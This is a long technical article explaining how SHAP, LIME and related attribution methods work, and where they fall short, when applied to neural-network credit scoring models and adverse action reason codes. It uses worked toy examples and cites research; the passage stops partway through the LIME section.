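# What SHAP, LIME and Sensitivity Analysis Can and Cannot Show About Neural Networks in Credit and Risk Models

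## Credit scores, neural networks and the reasons a lender must give

SHAP, LIME and sensitivity analysis are methods for explaining the output of a predictive model. SHAP divides a single prediction into amounts, one for each input. LIME fits a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single case. Sensitivity analysis changes the inputs and records how the output moves. Lenders and risk managers apply all three to models that estimate whether a borrower will repay. Those models have become hard to interpret, and a lender that turns somebody down often has to say why. In the United States, the law requires an adverse action notice, which gives the applicant the main reasons for a refusal or for worse terms.

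A credit model usually estimates the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fall seriously behind within a fixed period. The exact event varies. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues at the credit bureau Equifax modelled payments at least 120 days late within two years (*Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*). Tejero (2022), at the Bank of Spain, took mortgages as they stood in January 2018 and estimated which would be in default a year later (*Unwrapping Black-Box Models*). A credit score is typically this kind of estimate converted to a scale where a higher number means a safer borrower.

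### The scorecard and its reason codes

The traditional tool is the scorecard, and the usual engine of a scorecard is logistic regression. It adds up the inputs, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$z = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n, \qquad P(\text{default}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The second formula has no adjustable parts and always rises with $z$, so anyone who understands the sum understands the model. Tejero gives ten inputs as a realistic size, which means estimating eleven numbers. If an input's coefficient is positive, increasing that input raises the estimated risk for every applicant.

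Take an invented scorecard with three inputs: card utilisation (the percentage of the credit limit in use), the number of credit inquiries in the past year, and the age of the oldest account in years, capped at 20. Let

$$z = -4 + 0.03 \times \text{utilisation} + 0.25 \times \text{inquiries} - 0.08 \times \text{age}$$

An applicant with 80% utilisation, four inquiries and a five-year-old account has $z = -4 + 2.4 + 1.0 - 0.4 = -1$, which gives a 27% probability of default. The best possible applicant, with no utilisation, no inquiries and a 20-year-old account, has $z = -5.6$, which gives about 0.4%. If the lender gives the best possible applicant 850 points and subtracts 50 points for each unit of $z$ above $-5.6$, the first applicant scores 620.

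The industry's standard way to identify which inputs account for the 230 lost points is a rule called "points below maximum", which McBurnett and colleagues describe for logistic regression. For each input, the lender takes the difference between the applicant's value and the value that gives the highest score, multiplies it by the input's coefficient, and ranks the results.

| Input | Applicant | Best value | Difference × coefficient | Points lost |
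|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 80% | 0% | 80 × 0.03 = 2.4 | 120 |
| Age of oldest account | 5 years | 20 years | 15 × 0.08 = 1.2 | 60 |
| Inquiries | 4 | 0 | 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 | 50 |

The ranked list becomes the reason codes, short standard statements of what lowered the score. Lenders report the top four or five. One list in the Equifax paper gives, in order, the number of accounts with a balance, the percentage of accounts at credit unions, the age of the bankcard accounts and the number of inquiries. A code may convey little. For example, a consumer cannot tell from the second item whether to have more credit-union accounts or fewer.

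Even in a model this simple, the ranking depends on the point of comparison. Compared with an average applicant (say, one with 30% utilisation, two inquiries and a ten-year-old account), the same applicant loses 75 points for utilisation, 25 for inquiries and 20 for age. Inquiries now rank above age, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. The choice of reference is a more serious problem with SHAP.

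### What a hidden layer changes

A neural network puts intermediate steps between the inputs and the sum. In the simplest kind, a feed-forward network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed function to it. A common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The network then takes a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs and converts it to a probability as before.

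Two hidden units are enough to cause trouble. Let $u$ be utilisation in tenths of the limit (so 30% is 3) and $q$ the number of inquiries, and let

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,u), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,u + q - 3), \qquad z = -3 - 0.2\,h_1 + 0.5\,h_2$$

Utilisation affects the output through both $h_1$ and $h_2$. Each extra tenth of the limit used lowers risk by 0.2 through $h_1$. It also raises risk by 0.5 through $h_2$, but only when $u + q$ exceeds 3, which is when $h_2$ switches on. The net effect is therefore −0.2 below that threshold and +0.3 above it, and the level of utilisation at which the effect changes sign depends on the number of inquiries.

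| Utilisation | Probability of default, no inquiries | Probability of default, three inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 10.9% |
| 80% | 10.9% | 35.4% |

In general, the slope of $z$ with respect to an input is the sum, over the hidden units that are switched on, of the input's weight into the unit times the weight out of it. Every input helps determine which units are on, so the effect of one input depends on its own level and on all the others, and no single coefficient can describe it. Tejero's network, trained on about 3.2 million Spanish mortgages, has 19 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units each and 24,577 parameters.

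A model's output is monotonic in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, either never lowers the output or never raises it. The usual credit example is the amount past due, since a larger amount should never improve a score.

A non-monotonic response rises over part of the range and falls over another, as the no-inquiries column does. McBurnett and colleagues show one from an unconstrained network for subprime car loans, meaning that training did not fix the direction of any input's effect. As they increased the time since a consumer had last paid an instalment loan as agreed, the score rose to a maximum and then fell, although it should have fallen steadily according to both common sense and the raw data. They had a reason to look for such cases, because their employer developed the constrained network they recommend instead, but there is nothing unusual about this one.

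Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) gives an example from a model that combines tree-based learners with a network, where higher income raises the estimated risk if the loan is large and lowers it otherwise. The scorecard has no interactions in $z$, so cutting utilisation from 80% to 30% is worth 75 points to everyone, though the change in probability depends on the person's starting score.

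A monotonic response can also run in the wrong direction. In the same car-loan network, the score rose with the total amount past due, an error the Equifax authors attributed to overlap between the inputs. A non-monotonic pattern in the data may be missing from the network's response. Tejero found that default rates neither rose nor fell consistently with the principal of a mortgage, yet plots of the network's response to principal showed no such pattern. He suspected that the cause was the close relationship between the two principal inputs, initial and remaining, but could not confirm it.

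The points-below-maximum rule does not work unchanged in a network like this one. It needs a best value for each input, but in the toy network the best utilisation depends on the number of inquiries: it is 30% for someone with none and 0% for someone with three. Two such applicants who both use 10% of their limit could receive the same reason code, "utilisation", even though the first would have to raise their utilisation to improve their score and the second would have to lower it.

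### Four questions that one explanation cannot always answer

A request for "the explanation" of a score can mean at least four different things. The differences are easy to miss with a scorecard, because its coefficients are enough to answer the first two requests fully and much of the third.

People who ask for an explanation of a credit score may want to know which inputs the model used and how much each contributed to the score. They may also want to know whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the applicant's estimated risk, what the applicant should change (the literature calls this recourse), or whether the decision was right.

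The applicant to the toy network uses 10% of the limit and has no inquiries. The model used utilisation, which contributes −0.2 to $z$. Its direction is downward, meaning that somewhat more borrowing would lower the estimated risk. Inquiries have no direction here because going from none to one leaves $h_2$ at zero, although three inquiries would raise the probability of default from 3.9% to 6.3%. The resulting advice is to borrow up to 30% of the limit, but this holds only while inquiries stay at zero.

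Besides knowing which direction an input should move, an applicant seeking recourse also needs to know whether they can change it and what else would change with it. They can make their oldest account older only by waiting. Opening a second card would lower their utilisation but add an inquiry, which violates the formula's assumption that inputs change one at a time.

Even a full understanding of a model does not show whether the decision was right. A perfectly accurate explanation of the car-loan network would show that larger arrears improved the score, which would be a reason to distrust the network. In Pratama and Tseng's model, a record of earlier default had almost no weight of its own because the loan grade already reflected it. They argue that a notice that left out the earlier default might be accurate about the model and still mislead the applicant about the decision.

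Different people care about different items on this list. An applicant wants to know the reasons for the refusal and how to reverse it. A validator, the specialist inside the bank who checks a model before and during its use, mostly wants to know whether each input moves the model's output in a sensible direction across its whole range, including where there were few borrowers to learn from. Tejero points out that these models feed into the capital that banks must hold, so a supervisor has to know which inputs will move when the economy turns.

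The 13 banks that described their AI systems to the European Central Bank had no common understanding of "explainability", according to the ECB's summary, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). Most believed they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions. Some could name the risk drivers behind an output but could not describe the decision process.

### How far lenders use neural networks

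In that sample, ten of the 13 banks used AI for credit scoring, generally alongside older tools, and sometimes let it decide small retail loans automatically. Drawing on the same workshops, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that the banks relied mainly on decision-tree models for credit scoring and used neural networks mostly to detect fraud. They warn against generalising from so few banks.

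Trees look like the more common choice among the European banks for which there is recent evidence, but some large lenders use neural networks. Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, has more than 135 million customers. Its *Nu Holdings Ltd. Reports First Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026) states that it uses its NuFormer models for credit card decisions in Brazil and Mexico and for unsecured loans in Brazil, and that each personal loan request receives a price and an approval decision in under a second. Nubank describes NuFormer as a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models.

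The accuracy figures help explain that preference. The main rivals to networks are tree ensembles, which combine hundreds of small decision trees. In gradient boosting, one type of tree ensemble, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 default datasets. Its main measure was the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

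| Method | Type | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Pretrained network | 0.764 |
| CatBoost | Gradient boosting | 0.750 |
| T2G-Former | Network trained on the task | 0.749 |
| Plain feed-forward network | Network trained on the task | 0.740 |
| XGBoost | Gradient boosting | 0.725 |
| Logistic regression | Linear | 0.715 |

The best boosted trees and the best network trained on the lender's own data perform about equally well in practice, and a plain feed-forward network beat one of the most popular boosting packages. When Baesens and colleagues compared only the best method of each family, a rank test found no significant difference between CatBoost, T2G-Former and logistic regression, though with only 14 datasets such a test misses many real differences.

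On a public dataset of 32,581 applications, Pratama and Tseng found the older ordering, with 0.940 for a random forest (an ensemble of independently grown trees), 0.931 for the best network and 0.866 for logistic regression. In their test set of 6,517 applications, 1,422 of which ended in default, the forest missed 370 defaults and wrongly flagged 44 good borrowers. The network missed 401 and flagged 80, and logistic regression missed 473 and flagged 570. On this dataset, a lender that insisted on logistic regression because it is readable would make more than twice as many errors as with either of the other models, but choosing the forest over the network would not reduce accuracy.

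All of these numbers probably overstate the models' performance somewhat. In *PaMIR*, a benchmark from the company zypl.ai, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) object that randomly splitting the data ignores the months or years a default takes to appear, whereas a real lender can train only on loans whose outcome is already known. Their audit also excluded three of the twelve public datasets that Baesens and colleagues used.

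Unlike the other models in the table, TabPFN-3, the newcomer at the top, learned from large numbers of other tables in advance. A lender gives it a table of past loans with their outcomes, together with the new applications, and it returns probabilities without further training. Its lead over CatBoost was small but appeared on 13 of the 14 datasets, and it was largest where data were scarce. It also underestimated the average default rate on all 14, by 1.4 percentage points on average, which matters less for ranking applicants than for setting capital. Its predictions pose a new difficulty for explanation because they depend on the past loans in the table as well as on the applicant. Baesens and colleagues therefore want validators to check whether the attributions, the amounts credited to each input, remain stable when that table changes.

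## How SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs

A neural network has no fixed coefficients that a lender could use to see how much each input affected an applicant's score. SHAP gives each input a number, called its attribution, and the attributions sum to the difference between the applicant's prediction and a baseline prediction. It calculates them with a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Applying the rule is mechanical, but someone must first decide what the network "predicts" when only some inputs are known and whom to compare the applicant with, and these choices are contested.

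### Shapley's rule

In a cooperative game, players earn money by joining forces. A value function $v$ gives the amount that each possible group of players would earn, and the problem is to divide what the full group earns. Under Shapley's rule the players join one at a time, each newcomer receives the increase in earnings that their arrival brings, and the final share is the average of these payments over every possible order of joining. If the set $N$ contains $n$ players, player $i$ receives

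$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is what player $i$ adds to group $S$. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$. Three players can join in six orders, so the weight is 1/3 when $i$ joins first, 1/6 when $i$ joins second after a particular player, and 1/3 when $i$ joins last.

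The case for the rule rests on a uniqueness result. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, state it as three axioms for dividing the full amount:

- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
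- **Additivity:** if the same players take part in two games, each player's share of the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two.

Shapley's is the only division that satisfies all three.

### From players to inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which treats a model's inputs as players in a cooperative game and divides the prediction among them. The calculation starts with a value function, which gives the model's prediction when only the inputs in a subset $S$ are known. For each input, SHAP then computes how much the prediction changes when that input is added to each subset of the others, and averages these changes using Shapley's weights.

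The toy network from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. It computes $z = -3 - 0.2\max(0,\,u) + 0.5\max(0,\,u + q - 3)$, where $u$ is the share of the credit limit used, in tenths, and $q$ is the number of inquiries. An applicant who uses 80% of the limit and has three inquiries gets $z = -0.6$. The simplest value function replaces each unknown input with its value in one fixed reference case, such as an applicant who uses none of the limit and has no inquiries.

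| Known inputs | Record the network runs on | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, no inquiries | −3.0 |
| Utilisation | 80%, no inquiries | −2.1 |
| Inquiries | 0%, three inquiries | −3.0 |
| Both | 80%, three inquiries | −0.6 |

Utilisation adds 0.9 if it becomes known first and 2.4 if it becomes known second, so its attribution is the average, 1.65. Inquiries add nothing if they become known first and 1.5 if they become known second, so their attribution is 0.75. The two attributions sum to 2.4, which is the full difference between −3.0 and −0.6.

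SHAP normally repeats this for many reference cases, called the background sample, and averages the results. Suppose we add a second reference case, someone with 30% utilisation and no inquiries, for whom $z$ is −3.6. Compared with that person, each input contributes 1.5. The averages are then 1.575 for utilisation and 1.125 for inquiries. They sum to 2.7, which is the applicant's $z$ minus the average $z$ of the two reference cases. The contributions sum to this difference for any model and any applicant, a property called completeness.

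The shares also depend on the scale the lender uses to calculate them. Against the first reference case, utilisation accounts for 69% of the gap in $z$ (the log-odds) but 60% of the gap in probability. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo prefer $z$ because developers usually fit the model on that scale.

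A model with two inputs must be run four times for each reference case. Tejero's mortgage network has 19 inputs and would need 524,288 runs, so in practice software estimates the average from a sample of subsets. A later section covers how many runs that requires.

### What "unknown" means

In the toy calculation, the value that stood in for an unknown input had nothing to do with the inputs already known. Another option is to use the known inputs to guess the unknown ones. The two options have names:

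$$\text{conditional:}\quad v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,] \qquad\qquad \text{interventional:}\quad v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ the applicant's values for the known inputs and $X_{\bar S}$ the unknown inputs. If we know only that an applicant uses 80% of their credit limit, the conditional version averages the model's output over the inquiries of people with similarly high utilisation. The interventional version averages it over the inquiries of everyone in the background sample. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the inputs are statistically independent. Credit inputs are far from independent, since a household under strain tends to run up balances, miss payments and apply for new credit around the same time.

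Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because that version is hard to compute, their general-purpose procedure, Kernel SHAP, assumes the inputs are independent and computes the interventional version instead.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. Their example has two yes-or-no inputs that always agree, each "yes" half the time, and a model that outputs the first and ignores the second. In credit terms, suppose the first input records a missed payment and the second records the late fee that always comes with it. The model returns 1 for a missed payment and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 0.5. For a borrower who missed a payment, the output is 0.5 above that average, and SHAP divides this difference between the two inputs.

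Under the conditional version, learning about the fee reveals the missed payment, so the prediction rises to 1 as soon as either input is known. Each input comes first in half the orders and gets 0.25, so the fee gets half the total even though the model doesn't use it. Under the interventional version, learning about the fee doesn't change the prediction, so the missed payment gets 0.5 and the fee gets 0.

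Janzing and colleagues argue that the numbers fed into a model cause its output, whatever causes what in borrowers' lives. The interventional calculation finds the effect of one number as an experimenter would, by setting it by hand and letting the others vary as they normally do. They therefore objected to attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional version better, including one by Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019). According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), that work draws the unknown inputs from a multivariate normal distribution, a more flexible relative of it (a Gaussian copula) or the conditional distribution found in the data itself.

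In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) trained a linear model of diabetes progression on real data. The model used only three of its ten inputs, but the conditional version of SHAP also gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

They also found a problem with inputs that take many distinct values, such as income and balances. If nobody else in the data has exactly the applicant's income, conditioning on that income leaves only the applicant. When this is true of every input, the first input to become known is assigned the entire gap, and averaging over the orders gives every input the same attribution, regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to produce this result. An analyst can avoid it by counting near matches as matches, but the attributions then depend on how close a value must be to count.

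The interventional version has a different weakness because it runs the model on off-distribution inputs. Suppose the network uses balance, limit and utilisation, and an applicant owes \$16,000 on a \$20,000 limit. When only utilisation is known, SHAP might keep it at 80% and take the balance and limit from somebody who owes \$1,000 on a \$20,000 limit. That combination is impossible, because \$1,000 is 5% of \$20,000. Training did not constrain the network's output for such a record, but SHAP still includes that output in the average. Kumar and colleagues, who call the choice between the two versions "a catch-22", describe how Slack and others exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real records but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that Kernel SHAP made them look fair.

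A lender can remove the most obviously impossible combinations of inputs by treating linked fields as a single player. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) put balance, limit and utilisation into one block and replace all three together. Odd combinations can still occur across blocks. The block also gets only one attribution, so the lender can't tell from it whether the notice should mention a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation.

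### Entering the debt ratio twice

Kumar and colleagues also showed that the conditional version is sensitive to duplicated information. Suppose a low income and a high debt ratio add 12 units to an applicant's estimated risk, but only when both are known. Whichever input becomes known second is credited with all 12 units, so each gets 6 when SHAP averages over the two orders.

Now suppose the model receives the debt ratio twice, for example once from the application form and once from the lender's own calculation. The two copies are always equal, so knowing one means knowing both. Income now adds the 12 in the four of six orders where it does not come first, so it gets 8. Each copy of the debt ratio adds the 12 in only one order, so it gets 2.

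| | Income | Debt ratio | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio entered once | 6 | 6 | – |
| Debt ratio entered twice | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The predictions are the same for every applicant, but the debt ratio's total has fallen from 6 to 4, so adding the copies together does not restore the original attributions. If recent inquiries separately add 5, a notice with two reasons would list income and the debt ratio before the duplication, but income and inquiries after it. Lenders rarely enter exact duplicates, but near-duplicates are common. Tejero's network, for example, had both the initial and the remaining principal of each mortgage.

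Switching to the interventional version does not reliably help, since the answer then depends on how the network happens to combine the copies. Imagine three networks that all start from a reference case with a comfortable income and a low debt ratio, and that add 12 under slightly different conditions:

| The network adds 12 when income is low and | Income | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
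| the first copy is high | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| either copy is high | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| both copies are high | 4 | 4 | 4 |

On real applicants, whose two copies always match, the three networks give identical predictions. They differ only on records where the copies disagree, and the interventional version creates such records. No amount of borrower data could show which network is better, so training might produce any of them. This is an example of Kumar and colleagues' general complaint that interventional attributions depend on properties of a model that have nothing to do with what it learned from its data.

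One partial fix uses knowledge of cause and effect. A method by Frye and others, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, counts only the orders in which causes become known before their effects, so a copy derived from the original gets an attribution of zero. However, three orders remain in the example, and if they count equally, income still gets 8 and the original debt ratio 4, so the method does not restore the even split. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also brings causal relations into the value function, so that setting one input shifts those that depend on it in the real world. These methods require someone to specify which inputs cause which. This is hard to determine for utilisation, arrears and inquiries, and the attributions change with the causal structure chosen.

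### Compared with whom

Changing the point of comparison reordered the reasons even on the scorecard of the previous section, and changing the background sample does the same in SHAP. For a linear model, as Lundberg and Lee show, the attribution of an input under the independence assumption is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value in the background sample:

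$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

On that scorecard, each percentage point of utilisation subtracts 1.5 points, each inquiry subtracts 12.5, and each year of the oldest account's age adds 4. Suppose a declined applicant has 60% utilisation and five inquiries, and their oldest account is four years old. Suppose also that all applicants average 50% utilisation, three inquiries and nine years, while approved applicants average 20%, one inquiry and 14 years.

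| Input | Points lost against all applicants | Points lost against approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 15 | 60 |
| Inquiries | 25 | 50 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 150 |

Utilisation moves from last place to first because the applicant's figure is ordinary among applicants but very high among people who get credit.

US lenders may use either kind of comparison. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the official commentary on the notice rules gives two examples of acceptable comparison groups: applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and all applicants. Nair and colleagues list further options for a single reference case. It could have the best possible values, the median values, or the values at the nearest point where the model would have approved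 the applicant, possibly changing only the inputs the applicant can influence. Their own example uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input.

Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the approval line. A notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know where the application fell short of the standard more than how it differs from an excellent one. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the reference the applicant's own values for anything the applicant cannot change, so that those inputs get an attribution of zero. The resulting list is more practical, but it would leave out an unchangeable input even if that input had caused the refusal.

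The leading reason for a decline can still depend on which people near the approval line the applicant is compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit-bureau records, trained boosted trees on them and declined the riskiest fifth of applicants. They compared each of 400 declined applicants with 50 people who had only just passed, and repeated the exercise five times. They chose the 50 either at random or by taking those whose records the trees grouped most often with the applicant's. Switching between these two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of the applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which they knew because the data were simulated, changed it for only about 7%.

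One applicant in the study had an account more than 90 days past due and used 53% of a \$30,809 limit. The randomly drawn group also used 53% on average, and about half of its members had a late account. Compared with this group, the applicant's log-odds differed by 1.76. Late payment contributed 1.87, which other inputs partly offset, and revolving credit contributed −0.07. In the more similar group, everyone had been late, but average utilisation was only 27%. Revolving credit now contributed 1.14 and late payment 0.61, out of an almost identical gap of 1.75. The authors picked this case because the change was so large, and the 32% figure comes from boosted trees on simulated data. The contributions could shift more or less in a neural network trained on real applicants, though the mechanism would be the same.

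After choosing a population, a lender still has to draw a sample from it. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports five runs of Kernel SHAP for each case on a transformer built for tabular data. On Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers, the input with the largest average attribution across the runs ranked first in 70.2% of them when the background was a random sample, and in 80.3% with a more careful sampling scheme. On another loan dataset, German Credit, the figure was about 96–97%. When attributions are close in size, small changes can reorder the inputs. A lender can get a repeatable answer by fixing one sample, but the ranking would still depend partly on which sample was drawn.

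### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP with their own uniqueness theorem, which covers explanations that start from a base value and add one amount for each input. They argued that only Shapley values combine completeness with two further properties: an absent input gets nothing, and if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every subset of the other inputs, the input's attribution does not fall.

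The theorem guarantees a single Shapley division once someone has fixed what the model predicts for every subset of inputs, but it does not restrict how they fix it. In the debt-ratio example, the divisions (6, 6) and (8, 2, 2) are each unique, but for different games. Sundararajan and Najmi reviewed the versions in use and concluded that there are so many that the uniqueness result is "meaningless" as a reason to prefer any of them. They also found a gap in the theorem. Lundberg and Lee had dropped symmetry as redundant, but without it, a method that credits inputs in one fixed order also has all the stated properties. For a product of three inputs, that method can give all the credit to the last one.

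They then proved that when the axioms apply to the model itself, only Baseline Shapley, the single-reference calculation in the toy example, satisfies them all. Somebody must still supply the reference, and the result depends on the choice of axioms. One of them, demand monotonicity, requires that if a model's output never falls as an input rises, a higher value of that input never gets a smaller attribution. A different axiom, proportionality, requires that if a model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the reference is zero, the attributions are proportional to the input values. Replacing demand monotonicity with proportionality singles out Integrated Gradients, which accumulates the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference to the applicant. For example, if a model cubes the sum of two inputs, their values are 5 and 1, and the reference is zero, the output is 216. Baseline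 Shapley splits it into 170 and 46, and Integrated Gradients splits it into 180 and 36.

Deep SHAP, a fast version for neural networks that Lundberg and Lee proposed in the same paper, works backwards through the network layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that its output can therefore depend on how the network arranges a calculation. This means Deep SHAP can give different reasons for two networks that compute the same function. For the product of three inputs that all equal 1, with a reference of zero, Shapley's rule gives each input a third. Deep SHAP gives them a quarter, a quarter and a half if the network multiplies the first two inputs first, and a half, a quarter and a quarter if it multiplies the last two first.

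Some critics question whether Shapley's rule is the right way to share a joint effect. Kumar and colleagues quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms. Shanklin and colleagues give a credit example. A short credit history and high utilisation together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, and neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5 independently. Shapley's rule gives 2 each to history and utilisation, so a notice that lists the two largest contributions names late payments and inquiries. If the utilisation figure was a clerical error, correcting it alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the inputs named, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

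Ranking inputs by how much changing each one alone would alter the prediction does not solve this, because it fails in the opposite case, where a penalty applies if either of two inputs is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so this method attributes none of the penalty to either input.

### The defenders' reply

Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, argue that the two versions suit different purposes. An applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan needs attributions that are "true to the model", and the interventional version provides them because it credits only inputs that the model uses. A biologist who wants to know which genes drive a disease cares little about any one fitted model and needs attributions that are "true to the data". In a test with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a simulated drug response, the conditional version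 found more of the 40 than the interventional version did.

Their credit test used a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by attribution, reset up to ten of them to the average, starting at the top, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much further with the interventional ranking, but this result is almost guaranteed for a linear model. An input's interventional attribution is exactly the amount by which the log-odds would change if that input were reset to its average, so this ranking puts the inputs that lower the log-odds most at the top. The test clearly shows that the two versions measure different things, but it provides little evidence about whether applicants would be better off, or about models complicated enough to need SHAP.

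The conditional version may also help in lending. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, and the conditional version still attributed part of the model's predictions to that index, because it correlates with waist size and other inputs the model did use. This is wrong as an account of the model's formula, but it could be a useful warning to an auditor who suspects that a lender's model has reconstructed a protected characteristic from other data. Chen and colleagues concede that a plain correlation analysis might do as well. Duplicate variables are a problem here too. Kumar and colleagues note that two audits of the same model would produce different numbers if only one included a harmless input that exactly tracks the protected one.

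Merrick and Taly (2019) take a similar view of how to choose the background sample in *The Explanation Game*. They argue that every attribution explains why the model made one prediction rather than another, and that the person asking should choose the comparison deliberately. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) likewise denies that any one way of filling in the unknown inputs is correct in general. Kumar and colleagues accept that explanations are comparisons but doubt that SHAP's usual comparison, with the average prediction, is worth making. There may be no applicant with that score, and nobody may have expected it. Each attribution also averages over many partial comparisons, when the person asking may care about only one of them.

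The reply is mathematically convincing, but it puts the burden on whoever produces the explanation. For reason codes, the best-supported choice is the interventional version with a reference near the approval line, provided that the lender treats linked inputs as one block. Someone still has to state these choices, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for doing so. A validator can insist on seeing the checklist, but an applicant gets only the list of reasons and cannot tell whether "too many recent inquiries" would still have ranked first in a comparison with a different group of borrowers.

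## How LIME fits a simple model around one applicant

Whereas SHAP starts from a rule for dividing a prediction, LIME builds a small linear model, much like a scorecard, that imitates the network on artificial applicants who resemble the real one. The coefficients of this surrogate model are the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method on the premise that a model too complicated to imitate everywhere may still be nearly linear around a single case. Settings that the software fills in by default determine how large a region around the applicant LIME covers.

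### From artificial records to coefficients

LIME draws artificial records, runs the network on each one, and gives each a weight that shrinks with its distance from the applicant. It then fits a linear model to the weighted outputs, using a limited number of inputs, and reports the coefficients. In symbols, it looks for

$$\arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

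Here $x$ is the applicant, $f$ is the network, $z$ is an artificial record, and $z'$ is the simplified version of $z$ that the surrogate $g$ takes as input. $G$ is the family of linear models. $D$ measures distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for example by ruling out any surrogate with more than a chosen number of inputs.

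This example applies LIME to the toy network for the applicant with 80% utilisation and three inquiries. For each input, an artificial record either keeps the applicant's value or replaces it with zero, so there are four possible records. The weights below use the Python library's default width for two inputs.

| Artificial record | Inputs changed | Weight | $z$ from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
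| 80%, three inquiries | 0 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 80%, no inquiries | 1 | 0.64 | −2.1 |
| 0%, three inquiries | 1 | 0.64 | −3.0 |
| 0%, no inquiries | 2 | 0.41 | −3.0 |

The best-fitting linear model gives utilisation 1.81 and inquiries 0.91, where SHAP gave 1.65 and 0.75. LIME's two numbers add up to about 2.7, but the real gap between the applicant and the reference case is 2.4, so LIME lacks SHAP's completeness property. The surrogate also predicts −0.83 instead of −0.6 for the applicant it is meant to explain.

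Changing the kernel width alone can change these coefficients a lot. With a very narrow kernel, they approach 2.4 and 1.5, which is what each input contributes when it changes alone. With a very wide one, all four records count equally and the coefficients approach the Shapley values. This agreement is specific to two inputs, but the two methods are closely related. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) show in *GLIME* that Kernel SHAP solves the same kind of regression as LIME, with different weights and no ridge penalty. The ridge penalty discourages large coefficients, and LIME adds it by default, though the toy calculation leaves it out.

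### How local the default is

For tabular data, the documentation of the LIME library gives a default width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs. A copy of the source code, *lime tabular*, contains the exact weighting formula, which is the square root of the one in the 2016 paper:

$$\text{weight} = \sqrt{\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}\right)} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 0.75\sqrt{n}$$

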